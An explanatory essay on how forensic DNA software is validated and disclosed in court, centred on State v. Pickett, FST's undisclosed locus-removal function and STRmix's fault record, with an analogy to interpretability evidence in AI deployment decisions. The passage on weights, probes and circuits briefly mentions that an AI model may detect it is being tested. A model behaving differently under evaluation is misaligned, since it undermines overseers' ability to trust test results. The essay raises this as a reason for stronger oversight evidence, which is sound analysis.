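# Forensic software in court and the case for requiring interpretability evidence before AI deployment

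## How forensic software and AI models can be checked

Forensic software is software whose output a party offers as evidence in court, such as a program that interprets DNA or the code inside a breath tester. The two broad ways to check it are to run it on samples with known answers, called a validation study, and to have someone other than the developer examine its source code, the program's human-readable instructions. Developers and regulators of advanced AI have a similar choice. They can judge a model only by how it behaves in tests, or they can also ask for evidence about the computations inside it.

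In a murder case in Hudson County, New Jersey, a trial judge had to decide whether the defence could examine the code of a DNA analysis program. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he fled. Some of the DNA was too poor for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to both objects. No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for the state and cited more than thirty validation studies and publications. The defence asked to see the code before cross-examining him, because no independent study had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The judge refused in 2020, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey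 v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

### What the software does with a mixed sample

A forensic DNA test examines about two dozen places in the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and analysts label each variant, or allele, by its repeat count. Everyone has two alleles per locus, one from each parent, so a person might be 13/14 at one locus and 15/15 at another. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates the amount of DNA.

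An analyst can read one person's DNA profile directly from the chart if the DNA is in good condition. A mixture from three people can have up to six alleles at a locus, often overlapping, and the chart doesn't show which allele came from whom. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that faint samples make this worse. A contributor's allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray allele from contamination may appear (drop-in). The copying step also sometimes produces a false peak, called stutter, usually one repeat away from a real one, where a minor contributor's allele might also appear.

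Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how strongly such a sample supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. The program considers the possible combinations of contributors' genotypes and weights each by the probability of seeing this chart if the contributors had those genotypes. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods by how they set the weights. Early "binary" methods allowed only 0 (impossible) or 1 (possible). Semi-continuous programs calculate the weight from probabilities of drop-out and drop-in, and continuous programs also use the peak heights. The program then multiplies each weight by the probability of that combination of genotypes and adds up the results, once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that someone else did.

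An analyst still supplies much of the input, normally choosing the number of contributors, the minimum height at which a peak counts as real, and the two hypotheses to compare.

### The likelihood ratio

The two sums give the likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E|Hp) / Pr(E|Hd)

E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, and Hd is the defence's. The vertical bar means "if". A ratio above 1 favours Hp, a ratio below 1 favours Hd, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

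*A crime case involving a mixture of three individuals* (Gómez, Robles Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a Colombian case in which a bloodstain contained the DNA of two dead men and an unknown woman. At one locus, the stain showed alleles 13, 14 and 15. One man was 13/14 and the other 14/14, so the 15 must have come from the woman, whose second allele could be 13, 14 or 15. The frequencies of these alleles in the local population were 0.333, 0.251 and 0.110, respectively.

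Suppose, to keep things simple, that the police have a suspect who is 15/15 and that no allele has dropped out or in. If she contributed, the stain had to show 13, 14 and 15, so Pr(E|Hp) = 1. If a random person did, the probability is the chance that a random person fits:

Pr(E|Hd) = 0.110² + 2(0.110)(0.251) + 2(0.110)(0.333) ≈ 0.141

The ratio is 1/0.141, or about 7.1. In the actual case, investigators could test only the missing woman's daughter, which lowered the ratio for this locus to 4.9. Programs treat the loci as independent and multiply their ratios, so the combined ratio grows quickly. Gómez and colleagues got a combined ratio of 190,173 over 19 loci with one program. A second program, which also used the peak heights, gave 5,060,746 for the same stain.

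If the suspect is instead 15/16, a binary method would exclude her outright, because the stain shows no 16. *Lab Retriever* (Inman, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes a free program in which the user enters a probability of drop-out, preferably one estimated from the peak heights. Under its rules, and ignoring drop-in, a drop-out probability of 0.05 gives a numerator of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the probability that her 15 appears and her 16 does not. The denominator, which must now also allow for unknown people with a missing allele, is about 0.137. The ratio is therefore about 0.35, mild evidence against her. Raising only the drop-out probability, to 0.5, as might suit a very faint sample, gives a ratio of about 2.7 for the same stain, mild evidence that she was there.

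The choice of hypotheses matters as much. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example in which one set of DNA data yields a likelihood ratio of 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim's DNA is present, and 8 if the alternative contributor is the suspect's untested brother. They conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. This makes the programs difficult to check, because an examiner can compare a breath tester's reading with a blood sample but has no equivalent measurement for a likelihood ratio.

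The ratio is also easy to misread. A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the other person did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on all the other evidence, so they may not be a million to one. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. The New Jersey Appellate Division made this mistake when it described the ratio as comparing the probabilities that one person or another was the contributor.

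### The main programs

*When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026) reports that more than 100 state and federal laboratories in the United States have adopted probabilistic genotyping, and names STRmix and TrueAllele as the most used packages. TrueAllele is a continuous program with about 170,000 lines of code, which Cybergenetics keeps secret. STRmix, its main competitor, is also continuous and starts from prior assumptions about unobserved quantities, such as how much DNA each person left. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in thousands of prosecutions before retiring it. Breath testers such as Draeger's Alcotest 7110 estimate the alcohol in a driver's blood from a breath sample.

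### Admitting evidence and disclosing code

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. The older comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) recounts that the court did so because the polygraph had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Under *Frye*, the judge asks what the relevant experts think, but the test leaves open who those experts are. This matters for DNA software because forensic geneticists may be satisfied with validation studies, while software engineers would want to see the code.

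*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, has the judge assess reliability directly. The judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate, and whether standards govern its use. General acceptance still counts, but a method can pass without it. Federal courts apply *Daubert*, while New Jersey's criminal courts were still using *Frye* when Pickett's case came up. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) divides the courts' handling of DNA into six phases and describes the current one, which includes the dispute over mixture software, as unfinished.

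Both tests govern admission, meaning whether a jury may hear the evidence. Disclosure is the separate question of whether one side must hand over material for the other to examine. A judge can admit a program's results without ordering anyone to produce the code, or order the code produced and later admit or exclude the results. Disclosure can still matter at an admissibility hearing, where the defence may need the code to argue that the program is unreliable.

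Companies usually resist disclosure by claiming a trade secret, which is business information that gives its owner an edge over competitors as long as it stays secret. Perlin said at least ten other groups had built similar software and that rivals would pay for his code. New Jersey law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". In a criminal case, the party resisting disclosure must first show that the material is secret or confidential, and the defendant must then show a sufficient need for it.

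The usual compromise is a protective order, a court order that lets named people examine confidential material on set terms. Courts issue them routinely in commercial lawsuits over software. In Pickett's case, both sides accepted the idea but proposed terms so different that they would have allowed different kinds of check. Cybergenetics first offered to let a defence expert look at the code on its own computer, under supervision and on video, taking notes only by hand. Any breach would bring an automatic $1,000,000 penalty. The defence proposed a stand-alone computer on which its expert could use whatever software the work required and copy relevant lines into a report. Its terms barred anyone with an interest in a competing product and let the court decide the penalty for any breach.

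Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who was to do the review, objected mainly that the company's terms did not let him run the code. Perlin estimated that reading the whole program at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He meant this as a reason why nobody needed the code, but it also supports Adams's objection, because it shows that permission to read a large program is of little use without permission to run it.

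### Weights, activations, probes and circuits

Reading the source code of a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would reveal little about how the model behaves. The code describes a generic sequence of arithmetic, and quite different models can share most of it. Models differ mainly in their weights, the numbers that the arithmetic uses. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They start out more or less random, and training, rather than a programmer, adjusts them in tiny steps until the model's outputs score well on whatever the developer has chosen to reward.

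Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −1 that receives the inputs 2 and 1 computes 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The 5 is an activation, and it will usually change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. A real model does this across many thousands of units, layer after layer, for every word or word fragment it processes.

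Researchers have several tools for interpreting these numbers. One is a probe, a small separate classifier trained on activations. To build a probe that detects false statements, researchers run the model on many statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit a formula that predicts the labels from them. If the formula works on new statements, the activations carry information correlated with truth, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies false statements in the training examples, such as their topic.

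A circuit is a group of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of a model's computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or replacing some of its activations and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. This gives stronger evidence about causes than a probe can, but it is slow, and a typical result covers only one narrow behaviour.

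Someone who holds all the weights can run the model, record any activation and alter any number. That is far more access than Cybergenetics offered Adams, but it still falls well short of understanding the model. Source code is easier to review because people write it for other people to maintain, so it has named variables and comments, and often design documents and a log of changes. A reviewer can check whether a line of TrueAllele's code matches the published method. Weights have no such labels or documentation, and no published method specifies what any given weight should be. A single unit also often responds to several unrelated things, and the model may represent one idea across many units.

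Internal access and interpretability evidence are nearly the same thing in a code review, but they differ for AI. Internal access means access to what produces the outputs, which is source code for ordinary software and weights and activations for a model. Interpretability evidence means findings about the computations inside a model, drawn from its weights and activations and offered to support a claim about its behaviour. Pickett's lawyers were fighting for access. An AI developer already has complete access to its own model and may still be unable to explain why it behaved as it did. Because a model, unlike a breath tester, may detect that it is being tested, it is risky to rely instead on behavioural tests, which judge a model only by its outputs and actions.

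### The deployment decision

The AI counterpart of the judge's ruling is the deployment decision, which is whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. Usually the developer's senior staff decide. They weigh test results that come mostly from the company's own employees, sometimes along with reports from outside evaluators, and they often follow a safety policy the company wrote. A regulator can also make the decision where the law lets it set conditions on a release or order a model withdrawn.

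Companies often decide on deployment in stages. A company may use a model internally for some weeks, then give it to a few partners, then sell access through its own servers, where it can still add restrictions or shut the model off. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. In a court's admissibility hearing, the defence has an incentive to look for faults, and a judge with no stake in the product can order the other side to hand over material. But a developer deciding whether to deploy its own model has a commercial interest in the answer, and no opposing party takes part unless the developer invites one or the law requires it.

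## Tests of forensic software on samples with known answers

In a validation study, laboratory staff test a DNA program on DNA mixtures made from people whose profiles they already have, because nobody knows for certain who left the DNA at a real crime scene. They use the program to compare each mixture with the profiles of people who contributed to it and of people who did not. A likelihood ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false exclusion, and a ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false inclusion.

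### Making the mixtures and counting the errors

New York City's medical examiner tested FST on samples with known answers, and the state's forensic science commission relied on the study when it approved the program for casework. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, reports that the laboratory made 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people, varying the total amount and each person's share. The DNA came from blood, cheek swabs, and objects that several people had handled, such as a pen or a computer mouse. Butler (2024), in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Test Results*, lists 85 donors and samples of 6.25 to 500 picograms. A human cell holds about 6.6 picograms of DNA, so the smallest samples contained roughly one cell's worth.

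The laboratory compared the mixtures with their known contributors and with 1,246 non-contributors, whose profiles came from bodies in the city morgue and from a national data set. Some of these profiles covered only 13 of the 15 loci that FST uses, and the laboratory simulated the other two. The laboratory reported a false-inclusion rate of 0.03%, which would be roughly 160 false inclusions in about 547,000 comparisons if staff ran every possible pairing. They also made some four-person mixtures but dropped their plan to validate FST for those.

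Even in a laboratory, the contributors to a DNA sample are not always fully known. Staff cleaned some of the objects with bleach and ethanol before anyone handled them, but some samples still contained DNA from people outside the experiment. A mixture recorded as having three contributors might therefore have had four.

The laboratory never published the underlying data. After litigation in 2012 it gave defence lawyers a printed copy, which they scanned and partly transcribed. Matthews and colleagues used these data to rerun FST, mainly to measure the effect of an undisclosed function that the laboratory had added after validation. The figures below come from their runs with that function switched off. FST gave a ratio below 1 in about a fifth of the 1,245 comparisons between the 439 mixtures and their known contributors. False exclusions were therefore far more common than false inclusions.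 They can harm a defendant as well as a prosecution, for example when the person wrongly excluded is the real culprit.

An error rate also doesn't show how large the errors are, because a false inclusion with a ratio of 2 counts the same as one with a ratio of two million. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 of the mixtures with 700 non-contributors each and got 23 false inclusions in 28,000 comparisons. In 18 of the 23, the ratio was no higher than about 10, labelled "limited support" on the laboratory's reporting scale. One was above 1,000, or "very strong" support. The overall rate was 0.08%, nearly three times the laboratory's figure. The researchers had picked mixtures that the added function affected, which probably explains much of the difference, since the program made the same number of false inclusions with the function on.

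A false inclusion can occur even when the program works correctly, because an innocent person may happen to share so many alleles with a mixture that the data favour the prosecution's hypothesis. Butler and colleagues describe a NIST exercise in which the organisers included such a non-contributor. Scientists who ran four programs on the sample argued that a result including this person was a chance match and should not count as a false inclusion. Even a perfect program would make some of these errors, so although a low error rate is a good sign, a rate of zero may only mean that the test was small or easy.

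### The STRmix and TrueAllele studies

In the largest study of STRmix, Bright and co-workers (2018) collected 2,825 mixtures that 31 laboratories had made for their own validation of the program. The laboratories sent the developer their DNA charts, the profiles of the known contributors, their software settings, and the apparent number of contributors to each mixture. The mixtures covered eight DNA testing kits. According to *Published in FSI*, the STRmix developer's summary of the paper, 28 of the laboratories already used STRmix in casework, and the compilation was meant to fill gaps that a White House science advisory council had pointed out in 2016.

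| Contributors | Mixtures in the STRmix compilation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,315 |
| 4 | 1,263 |
| 5 | 182 |
| 6 | 65 |

The ratios for both contributors and non-contributors moved closer to 1 when a person's share of the DNA was small or the mixture had many contributors. A good program should behave this way, because such samples contain less information. Bright and co-workers concluded that faint samples are less informative but not unreliable. Butler and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a program whose ratios follow the expected trend may still give the wrong ratio for a particular sample.

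The number of published studies can overstate the evidence, because researchers often reuse mixtures. Butler lists 34 studies involving STRmix. One, from 2014, used mixtures from four donors, and at least three later papers used the same data. Reuse is a sensible way to compare versions or methods, but it doesn't add new people or new kinds of sample.

The TrueAllele studies were much smaller. Perlin (2011), in *TrueAllele Mixture Validation*, recalls a first test on 40 two-person mixtures of known composition. The program could get useful information from 15 picograms of the culprit's DNA, while human analysts needed 150. *New York State TrueAllele Mixture Validation* used mixtures of DNA from two or three known people in set proportions, read on two models of laboratory analyser. A 2015 study tested ten mixtures each of two, three, four and five contributors, but all 40 came from the same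 five donors. Another 2015 study used 40 mixtures from 11 donors.

Several other TrueAllele studies used evidence from real cases. Perlin's 2011 paper covered 16 two-person samples from closed cases. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) used 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases and made 111 comparisons with known individuals, using the program and two manual methods. Casework samples are more realistic than laboratory mixtures, but their true contributors aren't known. Researchers can count false inclusions by comparing the samples with random profiles, whose owners almost certainly did not contribute, but they can't tell whether a match to the defendant is correct. If the program gives a higher ratio than a human analyst did, it may have extracted more information from the sample, or it may have overstated the evidence.

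The state relied on this body of work in Pickett's case. The New Jersey Appellate Division counted 36 validation studies since 2009, seven of them published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven and gave professional guidance on the other. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews (who also reran FST), filed a brief as amici, outsiders whom a court allows to offer arguments. They said that 35 of the 36 studies involved current or former employees of Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies, and that the studies tested relatively few samples.

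The figure of 35 combines two groups with different interests. Cybergenetics sells the program, while a state crime laboratory is a customer that could have good reason to look for faults, at least before buying it. But once the laboratory has used the program in hundreds of cases, a serious fault would threaten its own past results. These interests matter even if neither group falsifies anything, because whoever designs a study chooses how hard the mixtures are and where to stop. Matthews and colleagues argue that developers tend to design studies that demonstrate a program's strengths rather than look for its faults.

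### Testing without a true likelihood ratio

A laboratory that makes a mixture knows who contributed to it, but not what the likelihood ratio should be, because the ratio also depends on the analyst's and the program's assumptions. If the program gives a true contributor a ratio of 10,000, the result correctly supports the conclusion that the person contributed, but no further measurement of the sample would show whether the ratio should have been 500 or 3 million. Some statisticians even argue that a likelihood ratio has no true value, so it makes no sense to give it a margin of error.

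One partial substitute is to check whether a program gives similar results each time it runs on the same data. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which three laboratories ran identical files for 265 DNA profiles through STRmix. More than 92% of the likelihood ratios were within a factor of ten of each other. This check is useful because STRmix relies on random sampling, but it doesn't show that the results are correct.

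Calibration is a better test. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can't be proved wrong by one dry day, but it should rain on about 70% of the days that get this forecast. Likewise, a DNA program is well calibrated if a ratio of about 100 turns up 100 times as often among true contributors as among non-contributors. This leads to a simple limit on how often non-contributors should get high ratios:

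Pr(LR ≥ x | Hd) ≤ 1/x

To see why, take all the possible DNA charts for which the program gives a ratio of x or more. The ratio is Pr(E|Hp) divided by Pr(E|Hd), so for each of these charts, Pr(E|Hd) is at most Pr(E|Hp) divided by x. Adding up Pr(E|Hd) over these charts gives the probability that a non-contributor gets a ratio of at least x. This probability can't exceed 1/x, because the values of Pr(E|Hp) add up to at most 1. So if the program's probabilities are right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. The same argument in reverse shows that no more than one true contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1/1,000 or less.

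The FST reruns allow a rough check of both limits. Among the 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors, the first limit allows 28 ratios of 1,000 or more, and there was only one. But among the 1,245 comparisons with known contributors, the second limit allows about one ratio below 1/1,000, and there were 186. On these numbers, FST's low ratios greatly overstated the evidence that a person was not a contributor. This is partly because the laboratory calculated four ratios for each comparison, using allele frequencies from four population groups, and reported the lowest as a precaution in the defendant's favour. Mistakes in transcribing the printed data might also have contributed, but neither seems likely to account for a gap this wide.

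Besides calibration, researchers measure how well the ratios separate contributors from non-contributors, because a program that gave a ratio of 1 for every sample would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

The very large ratios that prosecutors favor are also the hardest to check. Butler and colleagues quote forensic scientists who note that calibrating a ratio of one billion would take more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors. Calibrating the ratio of about five million in the Colombian bloodstain case would take more than five million. Researchers can reduce the number by simulating non-contributors who resemble the suspect and correcting for how rare such people are. But the correction relies on a model of how alleles are distributed in the population, so it is a weaker check than comparing real people with real mixtures.

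### What a run without errors can show

Developers sometimes report that a program made no errors of a certain kind. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If p is the probability of an error in one trial, then the probability of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

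(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a laboratory compares 300 mixtures with one non-contributor each and gets no false inclusions, the statistical rule of three lets it say with 95% confidence that the false-inclusion rate is below about 1%, though not that it is zero. If the true rate were 1%, about one laboratory in twenty would still get no false inclusions in 300 trials.

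If a program made no errors on 40 mixtures, the number in the first TrueAllele study, its error rate could still be as high as about 7%. If it made none on all 2,825 mixtures in the STRmix compilation, the limit would be about 0.1%. But the relevant error rate for a six-person mixture is the rate on other six-person mixtures, and the compilation has only 65 of those, which would put the limit at about 4.5%. A laboratory would need three million error-free trials to lower the limit to one in a million.

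The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. For example, the 40 TrueAllele mixtures were made from only five donors. If the program had trouble with a rare allele that none of the five carried, none of the 40 mixtures would reveal the problem. Likewise, comparing one mixture with 1,246 non-contributors tests the program on many people but on only one DNA chart. In both cases the effective number of trials is smaller than the number of comparisons, so the true limit is higher than 3/n.

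It also assumes that the test samples resemble those in casework, as if both were drawn at random from the same population. If they don't, p in the test differs from p in casework, and more trials of the same kind won't reduce the difference. A million error-free results on fresh two-person mixtures would be very weak evidence of how the software performs on a degraded four-person mixture.

### Other kinds of sample and later versions

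Most laboratories deal with this by limiting the samples they accept. *DNAmix 2021*, a study of laboratory policies, found that nearly 90% of participating laboratories set a maximum number of contributors. The most common limit was four, which 50 laboratories used, while eight had no limit. These limits are hard to apply in real cases because the analyst has to estimate the number of contributors from the chart, whereas staff in a validation study already know it. When contributors share alleles, a four-person mixture can look like a three-person one.

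In *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* (2011), Perez, Mitchell and colleagues at New York's laboratory studied this step separately. They made 728 DNA mixtures from 85 people and used the number of different alleles in each to write guidelines for analysts. They then tested the guidelines on 117 mixtures from objects that known people had handled. Validating the program alone, with the correct number of contributors entered, does not test for any mistakes analysts might make in estimating that number.

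Proficiency tests check analysts as well as their software. In one described by Butler and colleagues, participants received a four-person DNA mixture with some alleles missing. They estimated that there were three to five contributors, and their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸. There were also seven false exclusions. The participants also used different programs and hypotheses, so the contributor estimates explain only part of the spread. Most proficiency tests are far easier, typically with two people and plenty of DNA.

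Relatives are another difficult case. The non-contributors in a validation study are usually strangers to the people in the mixture, but in a real investigation the alternative suspect may be the defendant's brother, who shares many of his alleles. A false-inclusion rate measured on strangers will understate the risk of wrongly including the brother. The New York State Police recognised this gap in their own use of TrueAllele. In a memo to the laboratory's directors, *Proposal to incorporate four person mixtures and familial samples*, Caponera (2013) proposed new experiments on four-person mixtures and on relatives, including comparisons between parents and children, so the laboratory could expand its guidelines.

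Experts disagree about how far test results apply beyond the samples tested. Butler and colleagues suggest that good performance on harder samples, with more contributors or less DNA, can give confidence about an easier one. Heimdahl and Matthews were more doubtful in their brief for Pickett's case, saying that TrueAllele is "non-continuous", meaning that correct results on some samples don't rule out wrong results on others. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program can contain an instruction that runs only under certain conditions, and an easy sample may meet those conditions even if no harder sample in the study did. Both points can be right, because the statistical model in a DNA program probably does perform better on easier samples, while a coding mistake may show up on any sample.

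Changes to the software raise a similar difficulty. Upturn, an organisation that works on the fair use of technology, pointed out in its brief that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was released after all the validation studies that Cybergenetics and the state had cited. None of those studies had therefore tested the version that linked Pickett to the revolver and the ski mask. An update that may fix old faults can also introduce new ones.

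The strength of this argument depends on what had changed. A new screen layout would hardly matter, while a new way of handling drop-out could alter every ratio. An outsider can't tell which it was from the version number. Pickett's lawyers therefore asked for the version numbers of the components used in each study, along with records of errors and software updates. Cybergenetics could also have run the new version on the mixtures from its earlier studies and published both sets of ratios, without revealing any code. This would have revealed any change in the results for those samples, though not whether either version was right.

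FST went into use in April 2011, and the laboratory took it offline almost immediately for repairs. It returned in June with an undisclosed function that was not in the program the state commission had approved.

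## How errors and disagreements in forensic software were found

New York City's laboratory did not disclose its 2011 change to FST for about five years. During that time it refused to let defence experts examine the source code or run the program, even under a protective order. The change became known only after a federal judge overruled the refusal.

### The undisclosed function in FST

In *U.S. v. Johnson*, police had found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the program. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that FST's source code was relevant at least to a *Daubert* hearing, as the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* recounts. She ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence,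 but barred the lawyers and experts from discussing or sharing it.

Nathaniel Adams, who later sought to review TrueAllele for Pickett, examined the code for Johnson's lawyers. The code contained a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which added up the frequencies of the alleles seen in the mixture at each locus, separately for each of four population groups. If the total reached 0.97 in any group, the program left that locus out of the whole calculation without notifying the user.

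A total that high means the mixture shows nearly every allele people carry at that locus. The totals sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for true frequencies. One possible cause is that laboratories assign a minimum frequency to very rare alleles. Matthews and colleagues think the laboratory dropped these loci to avoid openly addressing the inaccuracy.

Leaving out a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1, so the omission can help or harm a defendant. In a validation sample called "pen B", the function removed three loci whose ratios should have been 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so removing all three cut the combined ratio by more than half, in the defendant's favour. Removing only the locus with the ratio of 0.53 would have nearly doubled the combined ratio.

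Published accounts differ on how the defence found the function. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits code inspection, saying nobody outside knew of the function until Adams reviewed the code. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, who develop STRmix, credit testing instead in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022). They quote an email from Adams saying his team became concerned when its copy of FST gave a different ratio for pen B from the one in the laboratory's validation study. The team then traced the difference to the function.

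The two accounts are compatible. The defence learned from the rerun that something had changed and identified the change by reading the code. Without the code, they would have had only one unexplained discrepancy, which the laboratory might have blamed on a difference in settings. Buckleton and colleagues accept that inspecting the code alone could also have revealed the change, because a comment plainly described what the function did. But the defence could neither rerun the program nor inspect the code while the laboratory withheld both.

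In 2017, Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, said in an affidavit that staff had recoded part of FST because of a problem with its mathematics. They ran a "performance check" on the new version but didn't repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission. Lien said they didn't need to tell the commission because the change did not affect the program's methodology.

ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order, and the laboratory did not object. She unsealed the code and the experts' findings in October 2017, and ProPublica published them. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases and replaced it with another program. The laboratory still defended FST's results and called Adams's criticisms cosmetic.

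### Measuring what the function did

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could run FST on the laboratory's validation mixtures with the function on and off. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures, or nearly a quarter.

It changed far fewer conclusions. Of the 1,245 comparisons with known contributors, 36 received a different label on the laboratory's reporting scale. The label moved towards exclusion in 24 and towards inclusion in 12. Three of FST's correct inclusions became false exclusions, and one of its false exclusions became a correct inclusion.

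Results also changed in both directions among the 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors. Switching the function on created five false inclusions, four of which had been exclusions and one of which had a ratio of exactly 1. It turned five other false inclusions into exclusions. Across the whole scale, 73 labels moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion.

The published paper nevertheless concludes that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. This conclusion seems to be based on its plots, which show the ratios for all four population groups, while the labels use only the lowest. Buckleton and colleagues read the plots the same way, though they call the effect small. The plots and the labels can both be right, because about 99% of the non-contributors had ratios below 1/1,000, and a ratio that rises from one in a billion to one in a million keeps the same label. But a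 court hears the reported ratio and its label, and on that measure the function created as many false inclusions as it removed.

Members of the STRmix team also took part in a separate study, in which researchers built a near copy of FST and applied the rule to simulated three-person mixtures. On average, leaving out a locus favoured the defendant if the locus showed six peaks and worked against the defendant if it showed five. The rule usually favoured people with rare alleles, because a match on a rare allele raises the ratio and the rule discarded that match. It often worked against people with common alleles. Buckleton and colleagues conclude that the rule did not systematically help the prosecution.

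The measured harm was modest, and Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. But Lien's reason for not reporting the change is hard to accept, because the commission had approved FST based on 439 mixtures, and the new version handled almost a quarter of them differently.

### STRmix's record of its own faults

STRmix's developers publish a list of the faults they have corrected since the program's release. In a statement about Pickett's case, STRmix (2021) counted 14 such faults and described how each was found.

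| How the fault came to light | Found by users | Found by the STRmix team |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed an odd result in use | 2 | 1 |
| Someone recalculated intermediate results | 3 | 8 |
| An outsider inspected the code | 0 | 0 |

Intermediate results are the numbers a program produces on the way to its answer, such as the ratio for a single locus. Someone can check them by recalculating them from the published formulas, by hand or with separate software. This partly avoids the problem that a likelihood ratio has no true value. Experts may disagree about which formulas and settings are right, but once they have chosen them, the calculation has a correct answer.

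STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* records that a laboratory found the earliest fault on the list this way. The program uses a formula that allows for distant shared ancestry within a population, and it sometimes counted the suspect's alleles twice. According to a STRmix notice to users, this happened only when the ancestry correction was on and the prosecution's hypothesis included an unknown contributor. The effect on the ratio was tiny. The fault caused no false inclusions or exclusions, so a validation study that counted only those would have missed it. But validation can also include recalculation. The table lists three faults that a user found by recalculating, and STRmix says each was found during that user's own validation of the program.

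Analysts at Queensland Health in Australia found the best-known fault while using STRmix in December 2014. The program gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether they ran an ordinary comparison or a database search. The developers released a corrected version within two weeks. According to Buckleton and colleagues, the ratio changed in 23 Queensland cases and stayed the same in another 37, partly because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion. According to STRmix's 2021 statement, the laboratory issued 24 amended reports, all before the cases came to court.

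This fault occurred only under a rare set of conditions, and overestimating the number of contributors made it more likely. The developers admit they had wrongly encouraged analysts to think overestimating was the safer mistake. They believe code inspection would not have revealed the fault and testing would probably have missed it too.

The record contradicts briefs that supported disclosure in Pickett's case. Heimdahl and Matthews told the court that flaws in STRmix, FST and breath testers often "went undiscovered until the source code was reviewed as part of the judicial process". The American Civil Liberties Union said that independent researchers had found errors in STRmix that produced false results in 60 Queensland cases. STRmix replies that the laboratory's own analysts noticed the fault, that the ratio changed in fewer than half of the 60 cases, and that neither code inspection nor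 a court case has ever revealed a fault in the program. If so, the briefs were wrong about STRmix, though what they said about FST was at least partly true.

This account comes from the developers, who have a commercial reason to play down code inspection, although they say that defendants should be able to have the code examined, and they let defence experts run the program. Their tally doesn't show that inspection is a poor method. Laboratories use STRmix every day and its developers test it constantly, whereas outsiders had inspected the code only three times by 2021. Use and testing would therefore turn up more faults even if they were no better than inspection at finding them.

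It is fairer to judge the three inspections by what they missed. STRmix's developers say that some of the faults they now know about were in the code at the time, and that the inspectors found none that affected performance. This is evidence against relying on inspection alone, but it is hard to weigh because inspectors work under confidentiality terms. Adams, who carried out one of the inspections, testified in a Washington State case that he had learned important things about how STRmix functions that he could not have learned from any other source. The court took him to mean problems that made the program work less well. The developers object that he never said so. The protective order prevented him from explaining what he had seen.

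The tally also reflects badly on the developers' testing before release, which missed all 14 faults. The STRmix team found eight of them itself, often while validating the next version, when the faulty version was already in use.

Some of the faults also look like ones a careful reader of the code could have caught. Older versions of STRmix chose the starting point for their random numbers by multiplying together the day, hour, minute and second at which a run began. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, which makes the product zero, so every run started in that hour used the same random numbers. A tester would have to compare at least two runs from that hour to find the fault, while someone reading the code would only have to notice the multiplication.

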